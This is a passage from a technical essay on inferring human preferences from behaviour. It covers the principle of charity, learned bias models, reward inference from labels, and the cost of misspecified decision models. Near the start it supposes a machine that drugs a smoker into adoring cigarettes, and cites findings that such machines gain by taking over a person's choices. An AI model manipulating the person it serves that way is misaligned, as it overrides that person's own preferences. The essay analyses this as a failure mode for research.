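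These interpretations matter because they determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine can give the smoker a drug that makes them adore cigarettes, so that each week of smoking is worth 2 to their new self. If it does nothing, the smoker smokes forever, which is worth 10 by their original utilities. With the drug, they also smoke forever, which is worth 10 by the original utilities and 20 by the new ones. Let ε be the probability, in the machine's view, that the new utilities are the ones that count. The drug is then worth

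20ε + 10(1 − ε) = 10 + 10ε

so the machine prefers to give the drug however small ε is, as long as it isn't zero. An attempt to quit would be better still, at least when ε is small, but it may not be within the machine's power. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same temptation in general: a machine that serves the preferences of an imperfectly rational person can gain by taking over that person's choices.

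Asking people what they want runs into the same problem, because Christiano's table of everything the person would do already includes everything they would say. If the smoker says "I wish I could quit", then under the greedy explanation, saying so has a utility of 1. The statement becomes evidence of what the smoker wants only if we assume that it is likely to be true. One of Armstrong's examples of a normative assumption is that when people say they regret something, they mean it. That would rule out the greedy explanation for a smoker who says they regret every cigarette.

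People also lie and deceive themselves, and correcting for this takes further judgements. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a system on a database of known lies, but points out that someone has to decide which statements are lies, so we would be asking people again. A commenter on a later post proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of, since we seem to discount the future less when we judge an action than when we take it. This would show where the two disagree, but someone would still have to decide which was right, as with the gym-goer whose wishes changed after paying.

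### The principle of charity

Philosophers had studied much the same problem decades earlier. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines us trying to find out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. We may know everything about Karl as a physical system, but we are told nothing about his mind. Philosophers who worked on this problem usually added a principle of charity.

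W. V. Quine proposed the principle of charity as a maxim for translators: if a speaker seems to be saying something absurd, the translator has probably misunderstood the language. Donald Davidson made it much stronger, arguing that we can interpret other people at all only if we assume that they are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. Davidson's assumption is mainly about the planner.

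Lewis also made assumptions about values. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl believes and wants what we would in his place. A separate principle of rationalisation requires Karl's actions to serve his desires, given his beliefs.

The smoker example shows why Lewis needed more than rationalisation. The greedy explanation satisfies that principle perfectly, as it would for any behaviour, so the principle alone excludes very little. Charity about values counts heavily against the reversed explanation, because few of us would enjoy withdrawal and hate being free of an addiction. But the two principles can conflict. Rationalisation favours the explanation that the smoker smokes because they want to, while charity favours the explanation that they want to quit and keep failing, if we think we would want to quit in their place. Neither principle determines how much irrationality an interpreter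 should accept in exchange for more familiar desires.

In a postscript, Lewis (1983) wrote that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", and that others of Karl's kind matter too. If all smokers must share one planner and differ only in their utilities, that planner cannot be the indifferent one, which would make everyone behave identically. But the greedy planner still fits them all, with a different utility function for each. Armstrong likewise argues that the impossibility result applies to the policies of all humans taken together.

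McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that charity is not necessary, because if Davidson were right, the traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds could not arise, which is absurd. The objection also matters for observers of choices, because a person can be badly wrong about the world and still have preferences. Evans and colleagues' walker may head for a noodle shop that closed long ago, and a charitable observer who assumed that the walker knew it had closed would conclude that they don't like noodles.

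Some philosophers accept that there is never one uniquely correct account of what someone means and believes, a view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. This is easier to accept when choosing between two equally good translations than when designing a machine that has to decide whether to help someone quit smoking.

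### How much must the observer assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about planners and utilities, together with enough data, will make inference possible. One natural assumption is that people serve their own interests better than chance would. This excludes the anti-greedy explanation, and we might expect it to exclude the reversed one too.

For the smoker, however, it gives the wrong answer. With the procrastinator's utilities, never trying to quit yields 10, while tossing a coin every week to decide whether to try yields 12.31 on average. With the reversed utilities, never trying yields −10 and tossing a coin yields −12.31. So an observer who assumed that people do better than chance in every kind of decision would keep the reversed explanation and discard the sensible one. The assumption is reasonable only for a person's decisions as a whole, including many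 ordinary ones such as coming in out of the rain or eating when hungry. The observer must then also assume that the person uses the same planner for all of them.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences if the researcher assumes something about what people care about. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in a row, and someone would rather have $10 if the next toss is tails than $11 if it is heads. If they care only about the money, they must mistakenly think that tails is more likely, but they might instead like tails for its own sake, in which case they have made no mistake. The assumption that the coin matters only through the money resembles an exclusion restriction, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

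In other cases, it is much harder to say what people care about. Armstrong compares three versions of anchoring. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented them instead of insulting them. The third is like the second, but the exchange is also broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. Something other than the product changes what people will pay in all three cases, so the classification depends on our view of which influences ought to matter.

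Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for teaching an algorithm to tell preferences from biases. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of each are enough to get the algorithm started. It can then make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain a vast amount of information about what people want. In the pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, so a few examples don't show where the boundary lies. The algorithm then treats a psychology paper as just another thing that a human has written. More intelligence would not solve this, because the difficulty is in the categories. Armstrong does not claim to know which scenario is right.

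Another approach is to change how people answer instead of modelling their answers better. Inferring a reward function from people's stated preferences requires assuming a model of how those preferences arise. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran studies with people to test whether they could bring the preferences closer to the assumed model. If this works, the observer knows more about the planner from having helped to shape it. But the theorem still applies to the new answers, so those answers alone can't show that people are now reporting what they valued before.

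Rohin Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, lists further possibilities. An observer could assume that what people say and what they do mostly point to the same values, with rules for the cases where they don't. A machine could also avoid fully maximizing an inferred utility function, for example by choosing at random among the better actions, so that errors in the function do less damage. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data together with the utility function, using weaker assumptions than that people are noisily optimal. Shah points out that these methods still need some assumption, because without one they would probably infer the negative of what people want.

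## Simulated agents with unknown biases: learning the decision model from data

Evans and colleagues could recognise only the biases they had built into their model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this limitation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to plan as the agent does, whatever its biases.

The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out if behaviour is the only evidence, so they assumed that the agent plans the same way in all similar environments. That is not enough by itself, because the same behaviour could come from an agent that has the opposite utilities and always chooses the worst plan by them, and such an agent also plans the same way everywhere. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's utilities in some environments, or that the agent is close to optimal.

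The example of Alice, who set off for the café but stopped for a donut, shows how known utilities help an observer infer unknown ones. Suppose the observer knows that she values a donut at 10 and the café at 22, that she is a naive hyperbolic discounter and that she makes no random errors. Her stop at Donut North then implies that k is above 1.5. Later, in another town, she walks past a bakery one step away to reach a restaurant three steps away. The observer doesn't know what either is worth to her, but with k above 1.5, the restaurant must be worth at least 2.2 times as much as the bakery. An observer who ignored discounting could conclude only that it was worth more. Shah and colleagues wanted a network to make this kind of inference without being given the hyperbolic form of the discounting.

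### Twelve agents on a grid

Their environments were random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a positive or negative utility. Each move could fail and send the agent sideways. There were six kinds of agent:

- an optimal planner;
- a naive hyperbolic discounter, like Alice;
- a sophisticated one, like Beth;
- a myopic agent, who sees only nearby rewards;
- an overconfident agent, who underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to bad squares;
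- an underconfident agent, who makes long detours around them.

Each kind came in two versions, one that always took the action it thought best and one that chose by softmax.

The network is modelled on value iteration, the standard way to calculate Q-values, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. It performs ten rounds of updates, but learns from data how to weigh the neighbours. Every step is differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in any number would change the predicted policy. The computer can therefore hold the utilities fixed and adjust the network until it predicts what the agent does, or hold the network fixed and adjust the utilities instead.

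In the version with known utilities, the network learned from 7,000 mazes and then inferred the utilities in 1,000 others. In the version that assumed near-optimality, the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent. Shah and colleagues then adjusted the network and the utilities together to fit the biased agent's behaviour in 8,000 mazes. For comparison, they also trained networks to imitate an optimal or a softmax agent and did not adjust them further.

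Each method's score is the true utility earned by the best policy for its inferred utilities, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives scores with the network replaced by an exact calculation that assumes a near-optimal agent.

| Agent | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Learned, some utilities known | Learned, starts near optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
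| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Softmax, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Softmax, naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
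| Softmax, sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Softmax, myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Softmax, overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Softmax, underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner from data worked better than assuming one. The gain was largest for the noisy time-inconsistent agents, but only when the observer knew some of the utilities. When it knew none, learning did about as well on these agents as assuming a softmax planner.

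For agents without noise, assuming optimality worked almost as well as learning the decision model, even when the agents were naive or sophisticated. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent who eventually reaches the best square and stays there has revealed all the information needed to find a good policy. A high score therefore doesn't show that the method correctly modeled the agent's temptations.

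The network was a large source of error. For the optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98.1 percent, 10 to 11 points more than the learned planners. It also outscored them for the naive and sophisticated agents without noise, although its model of those agents was wrong. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the agents without noise, but the exact planner failed badly with most of the noisy ones, and its average was well below that of either learned planner. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that allowed for noise, which they did not test.

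One comparison illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the network and the utilities in turn instead of together. The inferred utilities earned 85.0 percent of the maximum on average if the network had first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and −3.9 percent if it had not. Yet the two versions predicted about equally well what the agents would do when the walls moved. For the optimal agent, they were right 62.8 and 63.0 percent of the time. Their predictions alone would have given an observer no reason to prefer the version with useful utilities.

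The near-optimal start needs no labels, so an observer could use it with real people. But it assumes that the person is close to optimal, and with a smoker, the observer is trying to find out whether that is true.

### From behaviour straight to utility

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does without the planner and trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the utilities behind it. From some recordings of an agent doing a task, the network estimates the utility of any given state. Training reduces the squared error on states whose utility is known, whether or not the agent visited them.

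They prove that with enough training tasks, the estimate approaches the state's average utility among all agents who would behave this way. Acting on this average is the best an observer can do with the same information, because a policy's total utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of the states it visits. The proof assumes that new agents come from the same population as the training agents and that the labelled states cover every state a policy might visit. It also assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training finds the best possible fit, which is hard to guarantee in practice.

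The theorem doesn't remove the ambiguity. The two naive gym-goers described earlier behave identically, although without discounting one would gain 13 by buying a membership and exercising and the other would lose 15. The utilities the network infers for them depend on how common each kind of person is among the labelled examples. If there are three of the first kind for every one of the second, the network infers utilities of −0.5 for buying, −8.5 for exercising and 15 for what follows. The best plan is then to buy and exercise, which gains 6 on average but is a bad plan for one person in four. If the two kinds were equally common, the average would be −1 and the inferred utilities would favour not exercising.

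Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to either reach a hidden location or pick up an object and place it there. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, and 0 means being no closer than at the start. In one test, the network received only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred utilities still scored 0.82 at picking and placing, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true utilities. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

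In a harder test, the arm circled around the mirror image of the goal. The network had to learn from the labels that circling one place meant wanting another, and its success depended on how many labels it had:

| Labelled tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
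| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Robot trained on the true utilities | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most failures came from gaps in the labels. Where no labelled state was nearby, the network sometimes wrongly inferred a high utility, and the robot then learned to go there.

A variant needed far fewer labels. With 80 tasks, each labelled only with the goal's position, it scored 0.93 at reaching and 0.76 at picking and placing. It used ready-made controllers to move the arm and relied on tasks differing only in where the goal was.

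Schwarzer and colleagues also repeated the maze experiment. Their method came close to the maximum for all twelve agents and always matched or beat the learned planner with known utilities. They think this is because the method doesn't learn a planner and then invert it. If so, the imperfect planner is no longer the main obstacle for an observer who has labels.

But all the labels in these experiments came from the simulators. Real people's utilities are known in some tasks, either because an experimenter pays them for a particular result or because almost everyone wants the same thing. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a study that used the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate people's driving expertise. To use such labels for other tasks, the observer has to assume that people make the same mistakes in those tasks, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different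 biases in different tasks. For example, a smoker who is patient in a game played for money may still put off quitting.

Someone could label the smoker's own situation only if they already knew how much the smoker values being free of cigarettes. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating labels from people's ratings, preferences or facial expressions, but have not tried it. Any bias in the ratings would also carry over into the labels.

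### Estimating what a driver fails to notice

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the observer knows the utilities everywhere and wants to estimate one limitation, that people plan with only part of the scene in mind.

In their model, a driver chooses a set C of objects to pay attention to and then makes the best plan for a road that contains nothing else. The probability of choosing C is:

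P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λ_i × n_i(C))

Here V(C) is the value the resulting plan would have on the real road, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and n_i(C) is the number of type i. The weights λ are the biases. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative weight for ice, and so tend to overlook it even when it matters.

Without the biases, this is an existing theory of how people simplify problems. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tested it on 825 people who planned routes through mazes. The theory was more consistent than rival explanations at predicting which obstacles they attended to.

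Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver had a random weight between −50 and 50 for each type of object, and the observer saw 125 trips. The observer recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but not the weight for parked cars. Hitting a cone reduces utility by 10 units, while hitting a parked car reduces it by 100 and ends the trip.

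Suppose that noticing an object saves exactly these amounts. The log odds of noticing it are then the saving, minus 1 for the effort, plus the weight. For a driver with a weight of −20, they are −11 for a cone and 79 for a parked car, while for a driver with a weight of 20 they are 29 and 119. The two drivers behave differently around cones, but both always notice parked cars, so the observer can't tell their weights for parked cars apart. Dangerous biases are hard to estimate in this model because drivers with quite different weights all avoid the danger.

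The researchers also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver as someone with unusual preferences. They fitted a bonus for driving on ice, another for driving on ice between cones, the noise level and the discount factor. The best-fitting model was noisier than the inattentive driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The inattentive driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crossed only one of them. This shows that a few simple bonuses can't reproduce the effects of inattention. A utility function with a separate number for every action in every square could still match how often the driver makes each move, as it could for any softmax-like policy.

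In the most realistic test, the roads and the other cars' movements came from recordings of real traffic, but the driver was a program that could track only one other vehicle at a time. The biases concerned how the other vehicles were moving, such as whether they were on a collision course. For 215 simulated drivers, 12 minutes of driving each was enough to recover the weights reliably.

The ambiguity disappears here because the observer knows what drivers want. Assuming this knowledge is reasonable for real drivers, since nearly all want to arrive without crashing. But a driver in a hurry may see the ice and decide to risk it, and an observer who assumed standard utilities would mistake this for inattention. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human behaviour, and they leave joint inference of utilities and attention to future work. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite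 for Value Alignment* (2023) compared a simple model of such joint inference with the judgements of 100 people. The two agreed closely, though both could be wrong, as with the donut walkers.

### Agents who are still learning

The agents so far had fixed biases, but someone who has just joined a film service makes poor choices because they don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can infer from such a person's choices under two models of learning.

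In the more general model, the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that the person's latest choice is the best one does almost as well as the person. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's.

But the observer can't count on learning anything else. Someone who only ever watches thrillers may love thrillers or may like all genres equally, and has no regret in either case. So for any method of estimating the utilities, there is some learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

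In the other model, the person chooses by softmax using their current estimates, and the estimates gradually approach the truth. The observer can then simply count choices. With two genres, the estimated difference in utility is:

(1/α) × log(times chosen A / times chosen B)

Suppose the true difference is 1, α is 1, and the person picks the first 20 films at random, before they know their own taste. On average, the observer will estimate a difference of about 0.78 after 100 films and 0.98 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero as the observer sees more choices, although the guarantee is weak if the person rarely chooses one of the options.

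The information comes from the noise in the choices, because a softmax chooser keeps picking the worse option at a rate that depends on how much worse it is. The observer must know α to use this rate, and nobody knows α for a real person. When choices have later consequences, the guarantee covers only differences between Q-values in the same state and assumes that γ is 1, so potential shaping and unknown discounting remain problems. The guarantee also requires the person's estimates to approach the truth, which excludes the smoker who never learns that next month will feel like this one.

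Observers have had more success with real no-regret learners when they knew most of the utility function. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) inferred how much advertisers valued a click from their bids in Microsoft's search auctions. An advertiser's utility is the value of the clicks minus their price, so the only unknown is the value per click. Suppose a low bid buys 10 clicks at $1 each and a high bid buys 20 at $2 each. The high bid is better only if a click is worth more than $3, so an advertiser who settles on it probably values clicks above $3. Other prices give other limits. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) evaluated a version that picks the value for which the bidder's regret is smallest. In an experiment, the researcher can assign each bidder a value and compare it with the estimate.

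An observer can also get information from watching someone learn. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) considers a person trying out slot machines with unknown average payouts. Under a common rule for such problems, halving the gap between a machine's average payout and the best machine's makes the person try it about four times as often. An observer who knows the rule can therefore estimate the payouts from how often the person tries each machine. Guo and colleagues prove that the less the person explores, the less accurate any estimate can be. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) points out that an observer who never sees the payouts can't know which machine is best, and aims instead to infer how the learner thinks the machines compare.

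The choices of an agent who is still learning can reveal differences in utility that an experienced agent's choices do not. Suppose two vending machines give someone utilities of either 3 and 2 or −2 and −3. With α = 1, an experienced softmax chooser uses the better machine 73 percent of the time in both cases. A beginner values each machine at 0 until they try it. A beginner who tries the better machine first returns to it next time with probability 95 percent if it gave them 3, and 12 percent if it gave them −2.

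In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found the same effect in a simulation with four utility functions that differed only by potential shaping. With α = 5, an observer who watched 500 attempts by a learner became almost certain which function was right, but an observer who watched 500 attempts by an agent with nothing left to learn learned nothing about which was right. The learner's starting value of 0 serves the same purpose as an anchor action, because it gives the observer a fixed point for comparing each experience.

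The observer has to know at least roughly how the agent learns. Giles and Chan's observer did fairly well when it had details of the learning rule wrong, but not when it wrongly assumed that the agent had stopped learning. Other methods need more information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows how fast the agent learns, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) gives the observer the settings of the agent's policy after each update. Both are easier to get for a computer program than for a person. A starting value of 0 is also more plausible for an unfamiliar computer game than for smoking, which most people have an opinion about before their first cigarette.

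## What a wrong decision model costs

Most methods for inferring utility assume that people's only errors are random. If a person has a systematic bias, such as a short planning horizon or a false belief, the observer's decision model is wrong, or "misspecified". The observer can usually still find utilities that fit the choices, so the bias goes unnoticed and distorts the inferred utility function.

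Steinhardt and Evans give some everyday examples. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours concludes that they like walking. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords seems to want to reset them. An observer who wrongly thinks an action was possible for someone concludes that the person had a reason not to take it.

Procrastination also misleads an observer who allows only for noise, as in the earlier example of the task left until the last day. In Steinhardt and Evans's version, the observer's estimate of the reward after nine days of watching was close to where it had started.

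Checking the observer's predictions may not expose such mistakes. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal but wrongly expects the person to take two days off predicts only 98 correctly. One could object that real behaviour has more detail, and that the way a person studies shows what they are studying for. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but not reassuring, because language models built on grammatical trees for a long time predicted text worse than models that only tracked the preceding words, even though linguistic theory suggested they would do better.

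Acting on the wrong utilities can also hurt the person. Peysakhovich shows that an observer who assumes rational planning can recommend changes that make someone with an impulsive system 1 worse off.

### Worse than not watching

A single choice can mislead an observer. Suppose someone can eat a snack now or wait three hours for a dinner worth 10, which the snack would spoil. Their discount factor γ is 0.6 per hour, so the dinner is worth 2.16 to them now. The observer thinks they are more far-sighted, with a γ of 0.95, which would make the dinner worth 8.57, and attributes any remaining deviation from the best choice to softmax noise with α = 1. The snack is worth either 3 or 9, and the observer initially considers the two values equally likely.

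The snack is actually worth 3, and the person eats it. A far-sighted person would eat it 0.4 percent of the time if it were worth 3 and 60 percent of the time if it were worth 9. So the observer's probability for the true value, 3, falls from 50 percent to 0.6 percent.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how common such failures are. They used simulated people, because nobody knows the true utilities of real ones. The people faced 20 small random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible utility functions. Chan and colleagues gave them eight departures from perfect planning, each at various strengths:

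- softmax noise;
- optimism or pessimism about uncertain outcomes;
- an exaggerated or reduced sense of control over chance;
- loss aversion, combined with a weak response to large amounts;
- judging an experience by its best moment;
- a discount factor that is too low;
- looking only a few steps ahead;
- a form of hyperbolic discounting.

The observer applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the average of −log P, where P is the final probability it gave to the true utility function, so lower is better. An observer that never watched the agent and gave all 64 functions equal probability would score log 64, or 4.16.

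An observer who treated everyone as a softmax chooser with α = 10 did far worse than one who knew the person's bias, and could do worse than one who had never watched the person. This mistake mattered much more than which bias the person had. On a small grid, for example, a person who looked at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because they never considered a larger one further away. The softmax observer concluded that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much.

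The observer's model did not have to be exact. Observers who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong, or who confused steep discounting with looking only a few steps ahead, often did much better than the softmax observer. Shah and colleagues had found smaller gains from modelling biases, but they used a neural network that made large errors of its own, while Chan and colleagues calculated each plan exactly.

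### Why a bias can reveal more than good planning

Chan and colleagues found that every departure from perfect planning except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than perfect planning, provided that the observer knew the bias and saw enough choices. They had expected perfect planners to be the easiest people to learn from. Optimism was the most informative bias, and many of the biases revealed less when they were extreme.

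For example, suppose the snack is worth either 1 or 4, and the person makes no random errors. With a γ of 0.95, they wait for dinner either way, so the observer learns nothing about the snack's value. With a γ of 0.6, they eat the snack only if it is worth 4, so an observer who knows their γ learns its value from one choice.

Noise can also help an observer infer what a person values. A person who never errs always takes an option worth 1, 2 or 3 over one worth nothing. A softmax chooser with α = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, so an observer can infer the option's value from how often it is chosen.

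Chan and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated driver merging between two cars. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned, but not which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. In a separate test, a standard algorithm estimated all the weights in the driver's utility function.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the speed weight (at most 1.39) | Similarity of estimated and true weights (at most 1) | Score of a car using the estimated weights (at most 1) |
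|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.86 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. The drivers who planned three and five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The information gained is close to what an observer would learn if the three-step driver overtook at two of the four weights (0.693) and the five-step driver at only one (0.562).

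If the far-sighted driver does the same thing at every weight, a car that only has to merge on this road doesn't need to know the weight. The weight matters on a different road. Chan and colleagues prove that perfect behaviour can reveal nothing about utilities that determine the best policy elsewhere. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would help only if the robot had a good model of their short-sightedness.

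### When small errors stay small

No model of a person is exactly right, and even a nearly correct model can give utilities that are far from correct. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In any problem where actions vary continuously, a model with an arbitrarily small error can lead the observer to infer utilities with a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

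In Hong and colleagues' example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes their taste, with values near 0 for people who like low numbers and near 1 for people who like high ones. The observer assumes that everyone chooses by softmax. This is true except that people with a θ of almost 0 wildly overvalue a tiny interval next to 1. When the observer sees such a person pick 1, it wrongly infers that θ is near 1. The assumed model is still nearly right, because the interval is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks a number in it. The failure requires a very odd bias and an unlucky observation, and Hong and colleagues think it unlikely in practice.

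They also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose that when we plot the logarithm of any choice probability against the unknown parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Then:

average squared error in the parameter ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. The observer then chooses the parameter with the highest average log-likelihood. If this parameter is a distance e from the true one, the curvature means that its average log-likelihood is at least c × e²/2 higher than the true parameter's. This gain can't exceed the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model at the true parameter, because a gain of that size would already make the fit perfect. So c × e²/2 is at most the divergence.

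The condition can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best if the unknown parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound is also weak when c is small, as it is for people who are nearly certain of their choice. With α = 1, someone who takes an option over nothing 99 percent of the time values it at 4.6, while someone who takes it 99.9 percent of the time values it at 6.9. A model that is wrong by less than one percentage point can therefore make the inferred utility wrong by half.

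For an observer who has the wrong discount factor γ′, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most:

2 × (number of actions) × (largest utility) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

This limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, utilities between 0 and 3, and a true γ of 0.97 that the observer assumes is 0.98, the limit is 500, more than three times the largest possible divergence.

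Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. In three small mazes, small errors in the discount factor led to small errors in the inferred value of reaching the goal. They also collected games from ten people who had to land a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the observer's model step by step from perfect play towards the imitation. As the model improved, so did the observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land. In every experiment, though, the observer had only one number to infer, which is much easier than inferring a whole utility function.

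### A wrong α and a wrong γ

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one parameter value fits the data best. When every state and action can have its own utility, many utility functions fit equally well, even if the decision model is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this harder case in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring mistakes by squared distance. Multiplying all utilities by 100 creates a large squared distance but doesn't change which policies are better. A utility function with tiny values is very close to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders. They therefore use a distance that ignores scale and potential shaping. It is 0 if two utility functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they have almost nothing in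 common.

By this measure, assuming the wrong α causes no error in the inferred utilities, but any mistake in γ, however small, can leave them 0.5 or more away from the true ones. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

Two lines of algebra show the difference. Let α′ and γ′ be the observer's values, and U′ a utility function that reproduces the behaviour. With a wrong α, the observer needs α′ × Q′ = α × Q. With a wrong γ, the observer can keep the true Q-values, and therefore the true state values V, but subtracts the wrong amount for the future:

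Wrong α: U′(s, a) = (α/α′) × U(s, a)

Wrong γ: U′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ′ × Σ T(s′|s, a) × V(s′) = U(s, a) + (γ − γ′) × Σ T(s′|s, a) × V(s′)

A wrong α only changes the scale, but a wrong γ adds an error that depends on where the action leads. This error can be large even when γ − γ′ is small, if the future values are large.

For example, a collector can buy a painting for 100, keep it for a year and sell it for 104. Here α = 1, γ = 0.95 a year, and utility is measured in the same units as the prices. The collector accepts 73 percent of such offers, so the log odds are 1 and a year with the painting must be worth 1 + 100 − 0.95 × 104, or 2.2. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.98 gets −0.92 instead, and concludes that the collector dislikes the painting and buys it as an investment. If a gallery then offers to lend paintings for 1 a year, the observer predicts that the collector will accept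 13 percent of the time, but the true rate is 77 percent.

With larger sums, a smaller mistake in γ is enough. If the painting cost 1,000 and sold for 1,051, assuming a γ of 0.953 would have about the same effect. An observer who has to infer all the utilities can't rule out large hidden gains and losses, so no mistake in γ is small enough to be safe.

An observer who knew γ but assumed that α was 2 would value the year with the painting at 1.7 and predict that the collector would borrow 80 percent of the time. This is close but not exact, because the known prices fix the scale of utility. A wrong α is harmless only when the observer wants to rank policies in the environment where the choices took place. It matters in a new environment, or when the observer uses known amounts to infer discounting, as in a choice between 10 now and 20 later.

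Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for observers who are slightly wrong about the transition probabilities. They also show that even a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, if someone who is almost indifferent takes an option 50.1 percent of the time but is recorded as taking it 49.9 percent of the time, the observer infers that they prefer the alternative. The error does this person little harm, but a distance that ignores scale treats a weak preference like a strong one.

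These are worst cases, while Chan and colleagues report averages over 64 simple utility functions. An observer who can rule out utilities with large hidden sums may avoid the problem, as long as this doesn't exclude the true utilities.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows exactly when it is safe to treat a biased person as merely noisy. An observer who assumes softmax choice over hard Q will find the best policies if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. If several actions are best, the person must take them equally often. Someone who is careless in the evening and careful in the morning meets this condition. A smoker who would be better off trying to quit, but smokes in 73 percent of weeks, does not. The observer gets the whole ranking of policies right only if the person really is a softmax chooser with the same noise level in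 every state. An observer who assumes perfect choice has no such protection against any mistake in the model.

### A short horizon on purpose

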